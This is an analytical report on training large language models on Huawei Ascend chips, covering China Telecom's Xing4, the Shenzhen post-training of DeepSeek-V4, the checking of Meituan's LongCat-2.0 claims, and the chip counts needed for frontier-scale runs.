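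Measurements from CloudMatrix support part of this argument. Before the Shenzhen engineers improved their setup, communication accounted for 52 percent of the time their chips spent running kernels. Exchanges between experts made up only 14.5 percent of that communication, compared with 48 percent for tensor and data parallelism and 37 percent for pipeline parallelism. But the larger SuperPoD has shared links that CloudMatrix lacks, so expert traffic could be a bigger problem there.

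### Xing4 on 8,192 Ascends

*TeleChat to Xing4* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) describes in detail a large training run by China Telecom, a state-owned phone and internet company. The company's Xingchen AGI Lab, working with Huawei and the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, pretrained a mixture-of-experts model on 8,192 Ascend 910C "cards". The model has 285 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token.

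The team designed the model around the chip. Hu and colleagues consider the 910C strong in matrix arithmetic but relatively short of vector performance and memory bandwidth. Every layer adds vector work, such as rescaling numbers and choosing experts, so they compared a 60-layer design with a 45-layer one that had wider experts. Multiplying the number of layers by the width of each expert gives the same result for both:

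60 × 1,536 = 45 × 2,048 = 92,160.

The total size of the experts is therefore about the same. The 45-layer model also uses eight experts per token in each layer instead of six, so it does roughly a third more expert arithmetic. It still trained about 10 percent faster, because large matrix multiplications made up more of its work. Hu and colleagues say this design preserved quality, but they don't publish test scores for the two versions.

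Xing4's attention method is mainly meant to reduce the computation needed to run the finished model on long documents. Attention relates each token to earlier ones, so the computation rises steeply with length. Xing4 compresses the stored information about earlier tokens and uses a small component to select which of them to use for each new token. A later release will reuse each selection in several layers. For inputs of 256,000 tokens, selecting tokens made prefill, the processing of the input, 2.67 times as fast as compression alone, and reusing the selections raised this to 4.68 times. Decode, the generation of the output, sped up by only 18 and 27 percent, respectively. These results come from Huawei's simulator, and Hu and colleagues warn that a real system may gain less.

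The gains in training speed come from real hardware. The times below are for one training step on 1,024 neural processing units (NPUs), Huawei's term for its accelerators, with sequences of 256,000 tokens:

| Change | Time per step (seconds) | Gain in training speed |
|---|---|---|
| Wider, shallower model | not given | about 10% |
| Sharding instead of a pipeline | 36.4 → 31.8 | 14% |
| One chip updates each weight matrix | 31.8 → 28.9 | 10% |
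| Keeping the results that are costliest to recalculate | 28.9 → 26.9 | 7% |
| Correcting the indexer layer by layer | 28.9 → 24.5 | 18% |
| Reserving processor cores, 512 accelerators | not given | 1–2% |
| Reserving processor cores, 8,192 accelerators | not given | 5–10% |

The sharding gain comes from removing the idle time in a pipeline. Chips at the end of the line wait for the first results to reach them, and chips at the start later wait for the others to finish. With p stages and m batches of work, the idle share is

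(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1).

The team's original setup was a pipeline with four stages and eight batches, so the chips were idle 3/11 (27 percent) of the time. The new setup has no pipeline. Each chip stores slices of the weights, collects the rest of a layer's weights from neighbouring chips just before using them, and then discards the ones it collected. Removing the idle time alone would have cut the training step from 36.4 seconds to 26.5. The step took 31.8 seconds, probably because collecting the weights adds communication.

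The team also arranged this sharding to suit the network. Each SuperPoD keeps a full copy of the model, and chips exchange slices only within their own SuperPoD, where links are fast. SuperPoDs send each other only the combined corrections to the weights, mostly while the chips are still computing.

Sharding splits matrices across chips, but Muon, the method that updates Xing4's weights, has to process a whole matrix at once. At first, every chip with a slice of a matrix rebuilt the whole matrix and repeated the same calculation. The team then assigned each matrix to one chip, which did the calculation and sent the results to the others.

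The next two changes concern memory. Chips often discard intermediate results to save space, then recalculate them when working out corrections to the weights. Hu and colleagues chose which results to keep by comparing the time each takes to recalculate with the memory it occupies. In a separate test, they calculated the indexer's corrections after each layer instead of leaving them until later, so its data took up memory for less time. Both tests started from a step time of 28.9 seconds, so their gains can't be added together. Sharding, the Muon change and the indexer change together cut the step from 36.4 seconds to 24.5, a 49 percent increase in speed.

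The team reserved some CPU cores for training and moved background programs to others, which has more effect on a large cluster. The CPUs in each server prepare data and send instructions to the Ascend chips, and background programs can delay this work. Because the chips have to wait for one another, a delay in one server can hold up the whole cluster. If each server has a 0.1 percent chance of a delay in any step, about 6 percent of steps are delayed with 64 servers and about 64 percent with 1,024.

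Hu and colleagues don't report utilisation, and their step times can't fill the gap. Sixteen sequences of 262,144 tokens contain 4.2 million tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × 1.7 × 10^10 × 4.2 × 10^6 ≈ 4.3 × 10^17 operations per step.

That works out to 17 teraflops per NPU over 24.5 seconds on 1,024 NPUs, or about 4 percent of peak if an NPU is one of the 910C's two dies. But the formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is heavy at this sequence length. In one layer that the team profiled, the indexer and its training calculation took 52 percent of the forward pass's computing time. Developers usually do most of their pretraining on much shorter sequences, so utilisation over the whole run was probably far higher than 4 percent.

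The number of chips is also uncertain because Ascend software often treats each die as a separate device. *SLAI T-Rex*, for example, lists each "910C NPU" as having 64 gigabytes of memory, half of what a complete chip has. China Telecom's cluster is equivalent to about 6,500 H100s if its "cards" are complete chips, or about 3,200 if they are dies.

Either cluster could train a model of Xing4's size quickly. Hu and colleagues don't give the number of training tokens, but training on 20 trillion would take about 2 × 10^24 operations, a sixth of what the example model needs. At 30 percent utilisation, 8,192 complete chips would finish in 12 days, and half that number would finish in 25 days. Xing4 is therefore better evidence that engineers can coordinate thousands of Ascends than that they can keep a very long run going. China Telecom says it is now training trillion-parameter models on Ascends,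 which should be a harder test.

### Post-training DeepSeek-V4

*SLAI T-Rex* does report utilisation, but for post-training. Engineers in Shenzhen started with DeepSeek's finished V4-Pro model and updated all 1.6 trillion parameters on a CloudMatrix system. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) probably describes the same project, and reports the city government's statement that 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had been used for this kind of work.

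Besides rewriting kernels, the engineers reduced the time chips spent waiting for one another. They divided each attention multiplication between two chips instead of four, which reduced the number of exchanges between chips. They also rearranged the pipeline so that each chip handled several smaller groups of layers and was idle for less time. Until the number of tokens going to each expert was available, the chips ran a "shared" expert that processes every token. The engineers also moved the optimiser's data to the servers' ordinary memory and fetched each part just before the chip needed it.

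DeepSeek designed a different pipeline schedule for training on Nvidia chips, but it didn't suit the Ascends. It would have roughly doubled the memory needed for weights and their corrections, and the NPUs were already using up to 54.6 of their 64 gigabytes. Its main benefit is hiding the delay from exchanges between experts, which was a small part of the total delay on CloudMatrix. A method that works well on Nvidia hardware can therefore be a poor choice on an Ascend, even after engineers have rewritten the code.

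The final utilisation of 34 percent is respectable. At that rate, a 910C with a peak of 780 teraflops delivers about 267 teraflops of useful 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 at 40 percent utilisation delivers about 396, so the 910C would be worth about 0.67 of an H100, compared with 0.79 by peak speed. A team that used the open-source setup without improving it would get only about 0.23 of an H100 from each chip.

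The engineers trained V4-Pro on documents and worked examples about operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. Its average score on four tests rose from 70.2 to 77.3 percent, which is good evidence that the training calculations were sound. But the engineers didn't use reinforcement learning, which depends heavily on decode, so the result doesn't cover the types of training where the Ascend's slower memory matters most.

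China Telecom has built a system for reinforcement learning on Ascend chips. One group of chips generates answers while another updates the model, so neither group has to wait for the slowest task. If the model is updated partway through an answer, the new version continues where the old one stopped. Hu and colleagues describe this design in detail but publish no speed measurements for it.

### How faults appear

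Low utilisation makes each training step take too long, but it is the easiest fault to miss because the run doesn't crash and the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, falls as it should. The Shenzhen engineers' original setup was stable at 11.67 percent utilisation, and they found the causes only by timing each kernel and transfer.

A single slow cable or switch can stall healthy chips elsewhere in the system, because they wait for data inside an HCCL operation. The first error message may come from one of those chips instead of the faulty part. Epoch AI notes that systems joining thousands of chips need many more optical modules, ports and switches than a 72-chip rack, and that they fail more often. Even on a single server, Yu repeatedly saw a warning that could mean a process was either stuck or busy with a long task.

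Other faults crash the program. Under heavy load, Yu's Ascends sometimes stopped because a kernel had tried to access a memory address that didn't exist. The error codes didn't identify the cause, so Yu set up a program that checked the system every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Restarting is tolerable when a model is answering separate questions, but a crash in training usually stops every chip, and the team has to return to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its optimiser data.

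The cost of restarts grows with the cluster. Suppose each chip, together with its share of the network, causes one failure in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. A cluster of 8,192 chips then fails every

50,000 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 6.1 hours.

If the team saves a checkpoint every hour, each failure loses half an hour of work on average. If restarting takes another half hour, the cluster does useful work for 5.6 of every 6.6 hours, or 85 percent of the time. If failures were twice as frequent, that would fall to about 72 percent. Utilisation measured over a few steps without a failure doesn't include these losses.

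Numerical errors are harder to detect than crashes. One fault in Yu's system made several parts of the model's internal state identical without producing an error message. In training, a fault like this could make the loss jump, or just make the model learn more slowly. Bad data and overly large weight updates can also make the loss jump, so to find the cause, engineers can return to a checkpoint and repeat the same step with kernels they trust. Yu recommends comparing results with a reliable system layer by layer. Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison on eight devices when they reorganised their attention calculations, and the main loss differed by no more than 0.00053 over eight steps.

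Little public evidence exists on how often Ascend chips fail during long training runs. The Shenzhen engineers completed 800 steps on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller model, without an invalid result. They used 128 NPUs and about 840 million tokens, whereas pretraining takes trillions. At the failure rate assumed above, 128 NPUs would run for about 16 days between failures. China Telecom hasn't published a loss curve or a record of interruptions for Xing4's 8,192-card run, so that run doesn't establish the failure rate either.

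### From R2 to V5

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI doesn't say which problem stopped them. The failure is still informative because DeepSeek had more skill at programming chips and more direct support from Huawei than a typical Chinese developer would have.

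*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in running models but were struggling with the more complex work of training them. Xing4 and the Shenzhen project have since shown that teams can train large mixture-of-experts models on 910Cs. Both belong to organisations with good reason to support Chinese chips, and Huawei worked directly on Xing4.

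DeepSeek also released Ascend versions of several of its main software tools on September 30, 2026, according to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026). They include TileLang, a language for writing kernels, and libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. Other developers can use these tools, which could spare them much of the rewriting that CANN otherwise requires.

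Analysts disagree about how mature Huawei's software is. Shan and Patel call it "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA and points out that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can. How far CANN trails CUDA probably depends on the model being trained. For designs close to DeepSeek's, many of the hardest kernels now exist, and some of the faults Yu found in July may have been fixed. A lab trying a new kind of attention would still have to write and test much more code on an Ascend than on an Nvidia chip.

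Huawei also benefits from this work. It has its own large models, including Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion total parameters and 39 billion active ones, both more than twice Xing4's. But Shan and Patel argue that Huawei has no frontier lab of its own to prove what its chips can do, and that DeepSeek fills this role. DeepSeek is also reportedly influencing the design of future Ascend chips (Hess, 2026, *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*).

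The next test of Ascend chips could be DeepSeek's V5 model, which the company reportedly plans to train on them. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to a report by China's *STAR Market Daily*, which cited several industry sources. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) adds that the 950 would be the main training hardware. This is still only a plan, and DeepSeek has abandoned a training run on Ascend chips before.

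Moving to the 950 would require some new software work. Its CUDA-style programming should make it easier to use than the 910C. But kernels tuned for the 910C may need further changes to run well on it, and engineers would have to divide work differently across an 8,192-chip SuperPoD than across CloudMatrix. The 950DT also arrives late, which leaves DeepSeek little time to test a large cluster before a run in 2027.

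## Checking a claim that a model was trained on Chinese chips

News reports use the phrase "trained on Chinese chips" for achievements of very different sizes. Sometimes a developer has built a model from random weights on Chinese hardware. In other cases somebody has adjusted a finished model on that hardware, or only run it there. Seven questions, asked in this order, help to tell these cases apart:

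1. Which stage ran on Chinese chips: pretraining from scratch, post-training or inference?
2. Which chip was it, and who made it?
3. How many chips did the developer use, and does the number count complete chips or dies?
4. How many tokens did the model process, and how many parameters were active for each one?
5. How long did the run take?
6. Who confirms these answers, apart from the developer?
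7. How good is the model in tests that the developer didn't run?

The stage comes first because the amount of work differs so much. One of the Shenzhen post-training runs in the previous section used about 840 million tokens, while pretraining a large model takes tens of trillions. The next four answers can be checked against each other:

operations per second per chip = 6 × active parameters × tokens ÷ (chips × seconds).

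If the result is higher than the chip's peak rate, at least one of the numbers is wrong. If it is a tiny fraction of the peak, either a number is wrong or the chips were idle most of the time.

LongCat-2.0 is the best example to work through. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, announced this language model on June 30, 2026. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls it the largest model so far to complete full training on Chinese-made chips.

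### Stage, chip and number of chips

On the first question, Meituan's claim covers all three stages. Its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, attributes both the full training run and the large-scale deployment to "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work. Reuters reports that the company said it trained the model from scratch.

Meituan has not named the chip or its maker. Nugraha (2026) notes in *LongCat 2.0* that Meituan didn't describe the chips as Chinese in its launch post. But Reuters quotes a statement from LongCat's WeChat account crediting "domestic computing clusters", so the claim that the chips are Chinese does come from Meituan.

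Three clues point to Huawei:

- Meituan used Huawei's HCCL library, according to Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*.
- Each superpod has up to 48 machines. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 also has 48 if each server holds eight chips, as a diagram in Tan (2025), *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models*, suggests.
- Meituan's accelerators have "significantly less" memory than the 80 gigabytes of an Nvidia H800. One die of an Ascend 910C has 64 gigabytes, and so does the older, single-die 910B.

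The use of HCCL, Huawei's communication library, makes it unlikely that another company made the chips, and the 48-machine superpods suggest they are 910Cs rather than 910Bs. But xyzlabs notes in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* that outsiders inferred the use of the 910C, and that neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed it. Meituan may have a legal reason for its silence, since the US government warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could breach export controls.

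Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX all confirmed that their hardware supports LongCat-2.0, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026). Such support normally means that the finished model runs on a company's chips, so these statements don't show who supplied the training cluster.

Meituan puts the number of chips at "over 50K". In April, before the official launch, gmt8press (2026) reported 50,000 to 60,000, citing insiders. That number is plausible, since 50,000 of Huawei's 910C chips would be about 8 percent of the 910Cs it shipped in 2025.

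Two other published figures are implausible. BestHub's *Beyond DeepSeek V4* gives 5 to 6 million cards, more than three times what Huawei expected to ship in 2026. This is probably a translation error, since Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand. Meituan itself refers in one place to "tens of thousands" of superpods, but even 10,000 full-size superpods would contain 3.8 million chips, more than Huawei's estimated output for 2024, 2025 and 2026 combined. Meituan probably meant tens of thousands of cards.

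### Operations and accelerator-days

LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters. It uses between 33 and 56 billion of them for each token, depending on how difficult the token is, and about 48 billion on average. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about

6 × 4.8 × 10^10 × 3.5 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25 operations.

This is slightly less compute than the example model in the first section needs, and 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation could supply it in about a month. 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, reports that the launch announcement gave a lower figure of more than 30 trillion tokens, which would reduce the total by 14 percent.

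Meituan hasn't given start and end dates for the run, but it has published two clues to its length. The model card mentions "millions of accelerator-days", and 杨 reports a steady speed of more than a trillion tokens a day. At that speed, 35 trillion tokens would take at most 35 days. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's technical post, gives a consistent duration of more than a month. Running 50,000 cards for 35 days would use 1.75 million accelerator-days.

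The table shows what different totals imply. A complete 910C has a 16-bit peak of about 780 teraflops, and each of its two dies has half that.

| Accelerator-days | Basis | Teraflops per card | Utilisation if a card is a complete 910C | Utilisation if a card is one die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 million | 50,000 cards at a trillion tokens a day | 67 | 9% | 17% |
| 2 million | lowest reading of "millions" | 58 | 7% | 15% |
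| 3 million | middle reading | 39 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 million | high reading | 23 | 3% | 6% |

If training took three million accelerator-days and each accelerator was a complete 910C, the chips would have averaged only 5 percent of their peak performance. The Shenzhen engineers got more than twice that from Ascends before making any improvements. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 percent for pretraining when it estimates the costs of Chinese developers such as MiniMax.

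### Why the speed per card looks so low

The most likely explanation is that Meituan counted dies rather than complete chips. Meituan says its device has less memory than an H800, so the device can't be a complete 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, far more than an H800. Ascend users often count dies, as *SLAI T-Rex* does. If Meituan did the same, its cluster had about 25,000 complete 910Cs, and every utilisation figure doubles.

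The arithmetic gives nearly the same result for 50,000 of the older, weaker 910Bs as for 50,000 dies in 910Cs, so it can't show which chip was used. Only the design of the superpods is evidence for the newer chip.

Some of the accelerator-days may also have gone into work other than the main run. If the total was three million and the main run took 1.75 million, the other 1.25 million could include trial runs, restarts and slower training before engineers had tuned the software. Meituan hasn't published a breakdown.

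Long documents explain less. Meituan trained the model on hundreds of billions of tokens in sequences of up to a million tokens, which requires extra attention computation that the usual formula leaves out. If there were 500 billion of these long-sequence tokens, or 1.4 percent of all the tokens, they would add only 13 percent to the total compute, even if each took ten times as much compute as an ordinary token.

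Some of the gap is probably real inefficiency. Counting dies and using the steady speed gives 17 percent utilisation, about half of what the Shenzhen engineers eventually reached on a much smaller cluster. That is believable for a company's first run of this size on unfamiliar chips. xyzlabs reports utilisation of more than 30 percent, but 50,000 dies at that rate would have finished the run in 20 days. Meituan may have measured the higher figure over a short, uninterrupted stretch, or counted attention work that the formula omits.

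At 67 teraflops, each of Meituan's devices did about a sixth as much useful work as an H100 running at 40 percent utilisation. The 50,000-device cluster was therefore equivalent to about 8,400 H100s.

*LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier model that Meituan trained on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days. The model used an average of 27 billion active parameters, so training took about 3.2 × 10^24 operations. LongCat-2.0 needed three times as many, a large but believable increase for the same team.

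### Who confirms the claim

Meituan supplied every number in this calculation, so their consistency doesn't prove which chips the company used. About 10,000 H800s could also have produced the model in a month. Outsiders can use published weights to check a model's size and ability, but not what hardware it was trained on.

Meituan has published a blog post about the training but no full technical paper. A user asked on July 5 whether one was coming, and Nugraha found no reply a month later. Tabbit notes that no third party has verified the figures for speed and reliability. Meituan also hasn't disclosed the chip's maker or model, whether "50K" counts dies, the dates of the run, its average utilisation or how many failures it had.

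The reliability claims show why the last of these matters. Meituan reports that it cut the daily failure rate by more than 70 percent, but doesn't give the rate itself. It also reports "no rollbacks", which probably means that the team never had to discard a stretch of training because the model had gone wrong. It can hardly mean that nothing crashed, because at the failure rate assumed in the previous section, one per chip every 50,000 hours, a cluster of 50,000 chips would have about one failure an hour, or 840 in 35 days.

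The engineering details make the claim more credible. Meituan describes handling HCCL errors, detecting flipped bits, moving traffic off faulty links and checking that repeated calculations give identical results. Large Ascend clusters need this kind of work, and a company that had quietly trained on Nvidia chips would have had little reason to do it. Together with the memory and superpod clues, these details make it likely that Meituan pretrained LongCat-2.0 on Ascends. The exact number of chips and the efficiency of the run are much less certain.

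China Telecom offered outsiders a little more evidence for its own model, Xing4. According to Chi and Xu, it livestreamed its training system for three days in late November, showing the status of more than 8,000 Ascend cards. Viewers could see that the cards were busy, but not what they were calculating. Complete training logs, or a statement from the chip supplier about the run, would be stronger evidence. A fuller account of how Meituan trained LongCat-2.5, a newer model it launched on November 2, could show whether its first run was repeatable.

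### How good LongCat-2.0 is

A developer could finish a long training run on Chinese chips and still get a weak model, for example because numerical errors slowed its learning. Independent tests are the best way to check how good the model is. Most published scores for LongCat-2.0 come from Meituan, which ran the model through ten tests and compared it with American models.

On SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5 percent, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. LongCat-2.0 trailed Opus 4.8 on seven of the ten tests, including all four for which Meituan took Opus 4.8's score from Anthropic's report. It led only on tests where Meituan measured both models itself. One of those, RWSearch, is Meituan's own test. The comparison left out Chinese open-weight models, LongCat-2.0's closest competitors.

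Use by outside developers is more independent evidence but harder to interpret. A preview became one of the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models. Nugraha found that it had been free there for about two months under the name Owl Alpha, so its popularity partly reflects the price. One user who had run 3.6 billion tokens through it praised how well it followed instructions and carried out long plans, but another considered it far worse than GPT-5.5.

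xyzlabs summarises the opinion of developers as close to Claude Opus 4.6 for work with tools, and between two versions of Zhipu's GLM, 5.1 and 5.2, for coding. LongCat-2.0 was therefore probably a step below the frontier when Meituan released it. Outsiders can test this for themselves now that the weights are public, but the smallest setup that developers have verified needs eight Nvidia B300s, which would cost about $320,000 at the price used earlier.

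### Applying the questions to other models

| Model | Stage on Chinese chips | Chips | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | Pretraining from scratch and all later stages | More than 50,000, probably Ascend 910C dies | Meituan |
| Xing4 | Pretraining from scratch and later stages | 8,192 Ascend 910C "cards" | China Telecom and Huawei |
| Seed-OSS | Pretraining | Not named | ByteDance |
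| GLM-Image | Not clear from the headline claim | Not established | Press report |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Shenzhen version | Post-training only | About 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | *SLAI T-Rex* and the Shenzhen government |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, original | Inference only | Ascend | Press report |
| DeepSeek V5 | Pretraining, planned for 2027 | Ascend 950 | Unnamed industry sources |

ByteDance has disclosed much less than Meituan. In December 2026 its AI research division, Seed, confirmed that it had completed the pretraining of its Seed-OSS language models on domestic chips. ByteDance released those models in 2025, according to *国产大模型配国产芯片，会不会成未来AI发展主流？* (硬件小课堂, 2026), so the pretraining would have happened well before LongCat-2.0. But the reports don't name the chip or give the number of chips or the length of the run. Without those details, readers can't check the claim by arithmetic, and it may describe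 a much smaller project.

The claim came from Zhu Wenjia, a ByteDance manager responsible for post-training. 东方财富网's *字节Seed：未来国产算力可能会为大规模训练提供关键支撑* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged a fairly large gap between his team and the frontier labs. 硬件小课堂 adds that Alibaba has begun training its next Qwen model on chips from its own T-Head unit. That report identifies the chips' maker, but because the run is unfinished, it isn't yet evidence that the chips are reliable enough to complete one.

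A headline about a model trained on Chinese chips may refer only to later stages of training. In June, Shen's *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (2026) announced five models "trained on local chips", including Zhipu's GLM-Image and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro had gone through only later stages of training on Chinese hardware. Shen writes that "none of China's top models" were then known to have been pretrained on such chips. Meituan made its claim for LongCat-2.0 two weeks later. GLM-Image is also an image model, so even complete training on Chinese chips would be weak evidence about language models with a trillion parameters.

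According to Shen, DeepSeek used Chinese chips only for inference with the V4-Pro model it released in April 2026. This implies that it pretrained the model on foreign chips, most likely Nvidia's. A separate team that included Huawei then post-trained the finished model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Someone who reads only about this post-training could easily conclude that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei chips.

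The evidence that DeepSeek runs models on Ascends is much stronger. On December 1 it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve them on Huawei's chips, along with performance data from live operation. With inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received 138 tokens per second, according to Chi and Xu. Those figures show that Ascends can support a fast commercial service, but not that they can complete a pretraining run, which needs thousands of chips to work in sync for weeks.

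DeepSeek V5 would be the first of the company's main models to use Ascends for pretraining. The original Chinese report, 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), specifically mentions that stage. The English articles that repeat this report don't independently confirm it. DeepSeek had not officially confirmed the plan as of early November, according to Radar Digital's *DeepSeek V5 could be trained with Huawei Ascend 950 in 2027* (2026). Li describes the 950 as the "core" training hardware, so other chips could also be used. If DeepSeek does release V5 as an Ascend-trained model, the first thing to check will be whether Nvidia chips did any of the pretraining.

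## Comparing the supply with what a frontier model needs

China has perhaps an eighth of the world's AI computing power, and Huawei produces less than a twentieth as much each year as Nvidia. These shares matter less for training any one model than the number of operations it takes, so a small share of a very large total can still be enough.

### One run on 50,000 Ascends

Take a cluster of 50,000 complete Ascend 910Cs, equal to about 4.5 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. At 30 percent utilisation it performs

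50,000 × 7.8 × 10^14 × 0.30 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second,

and finishes 10^26 operations in about 99 days. The table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger runs and for a badly tuned cluster.

| Operations | Time at 30% utilisation | Time at 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (about the size of LongCat-2.0's run) | 10 days | 30 days |
| 10^26 | 99 days | 297 days |
| 10^27 | 2.7 years | 8.1 years |

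The two utilisation rates are close to what the Shenzhen engineers measured on 910Cs after and before tuning their software. A developer could accept a 99-day run, but a 297-day run would probably produce a model that was out of date when it was finished.

Breakdowns would add to these times. A cluster of this size has a failure every hour at the failure rate assumed earlier. If the team saves a checkpoint every ten minutes and needs half an hour to restart after each failure, it loses about 39 percent of its time, and the 99-day run takes about 160 days.

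Such a cluster is too small for a run of 10^27 operations. To finish one in 100 days at 30 percent utilisation, a developer would need nearly 500,000 910Cs, more than Huawei was expected to build in 2026. The 160,000 newer Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install could do 10^26 operations in 24 days and 10^27 in 241, if they trained in FP8 and also reached 30 percent utilisation. However, DeepSeek intends to use them to run models, not train them, and nobody has yet shown that utilisation on so many 950s.

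### How much compute leading models take

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed an upper bound for most of its recent models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer (Kaplan 2026), says that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably less. The figure includes post-training, according to a clarification relayed on the forum LessWrong (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

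By this standard, one large Ascend cluster could train a model at the level of many 2026 Claude releases in a few months, but the developer would also need Anthropic's methods. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, although it can't see their data. A Chinese lab half as efficient would need twice as many operations for the same result, so training would take 198 days instead of 99.

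"Most" also allows for the strongest models having used more. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably did. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that better methods since then would let a developer reach the same level with 10^26. For Anthropic's next, larger model he guesses 1.5 × 10^27, which would take 50,000 910Cs about four years. He had earlier expected 6 × 10^27, in 8-bit arithmetic, so such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of several.

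Kaplan expects the training run itself to matter less over time. He thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

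### What a single run leaves out

A single training run can be a small part of a lab's computing budget. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation, which would cost $140 million at a plausible rental price of $2 an hour. Anthropic's research spending in those six months would have paid for at least 30 such runs, so even ten would have used less than a third of it.

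The rest is used for work that isn't included in a model's operation count. Researchers try out new designs on small models, abandon runs that go wrong, generate training data with existing models and test each version. According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of a typical model's training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Post-training and data generation have since come to use much more compute, and many counts still omit them.

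MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, has published a partial compute breakdown for M4, the model it released in early December 2026. MiniMax reports that reinforcement learning and evaluation take 30 to 40 percent of its research compute, and that M4's own reinforcement learning used 20 percent as much compute as its pretraining. Pretraining can therefore have taken at most 60 to 70 percent of research compute, and the final reinforcement learning at most 12 to 14 percent. That leaves at least 16 percent for evaluation and trial runs of reinforcement learning. MiniMax wants to raise reinforcement learning from 20 to 50 percent of pretraining compute, according to a summary of its plans that accompanies a review of M4, *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* (有机大橘子, 2026).

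These shares can be turned into a number of chips. Suppose a laboratory finishes one model a year, spends a third of its chip time on serving users and runs everything on 910Cs at 30 percent utilisation:

| Final run's share of research compute | 910Cs needed for a 10^26 model | 910Cs needed for a 10^27 model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no experiments at all) | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 50% | 41,000 | 410,000 |
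| 20% | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 5% | 410,000 | 4.1 million |

In the third row, a laboratory training a 10^26 model needs the equivalent of about 9 percent of Huawei's expected 2026 output, and one training a 10^27 model needs about 90 percent. China's small share of world compute is therefore enough for models of the smaller size, even with a sensible research programme around them, but one developer training at the larger size would leave few Huawei chips for others that year. The share of compute spent on experiments matters almost as much as the size of the final run. A laboratory whose final runs used a small part of its research compute, as Anthropic's seem to, would need several times as many chips for the same model as one that mostly applied methods it already knew.

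### Doing more with the same chips

Better training methods steadily reduce the compute that a given level of capability requires. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a single scale so that they could compare models released years apart, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate the requirement falls tenfold in

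ln(10) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 1.3 years.

A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could then match today's best model about 15 months late, if it learned the new methods as they appeared. The leader benefits from the same methods, so efficiency gains alone let a follower keep the gap constant but not narrow it.

Followers can learn with less compute. They can copy a published technique without repeating the failed experiments that led to it, and Chinese developers publish a great deal for one another to use. They can also use distillation, which trains a weaker model to reproduce a stronger model's worked answers to problems. Training a model with 66 billion active parameters, as M4 has, on a trillion tokens of such answers takes about 4 × 10^23 operations, less than half a percent of a 10^26-operation run. The weaker model doesn't have to find the answers by trial and error, which is the part of reinforcement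 learning that takes the most compute.

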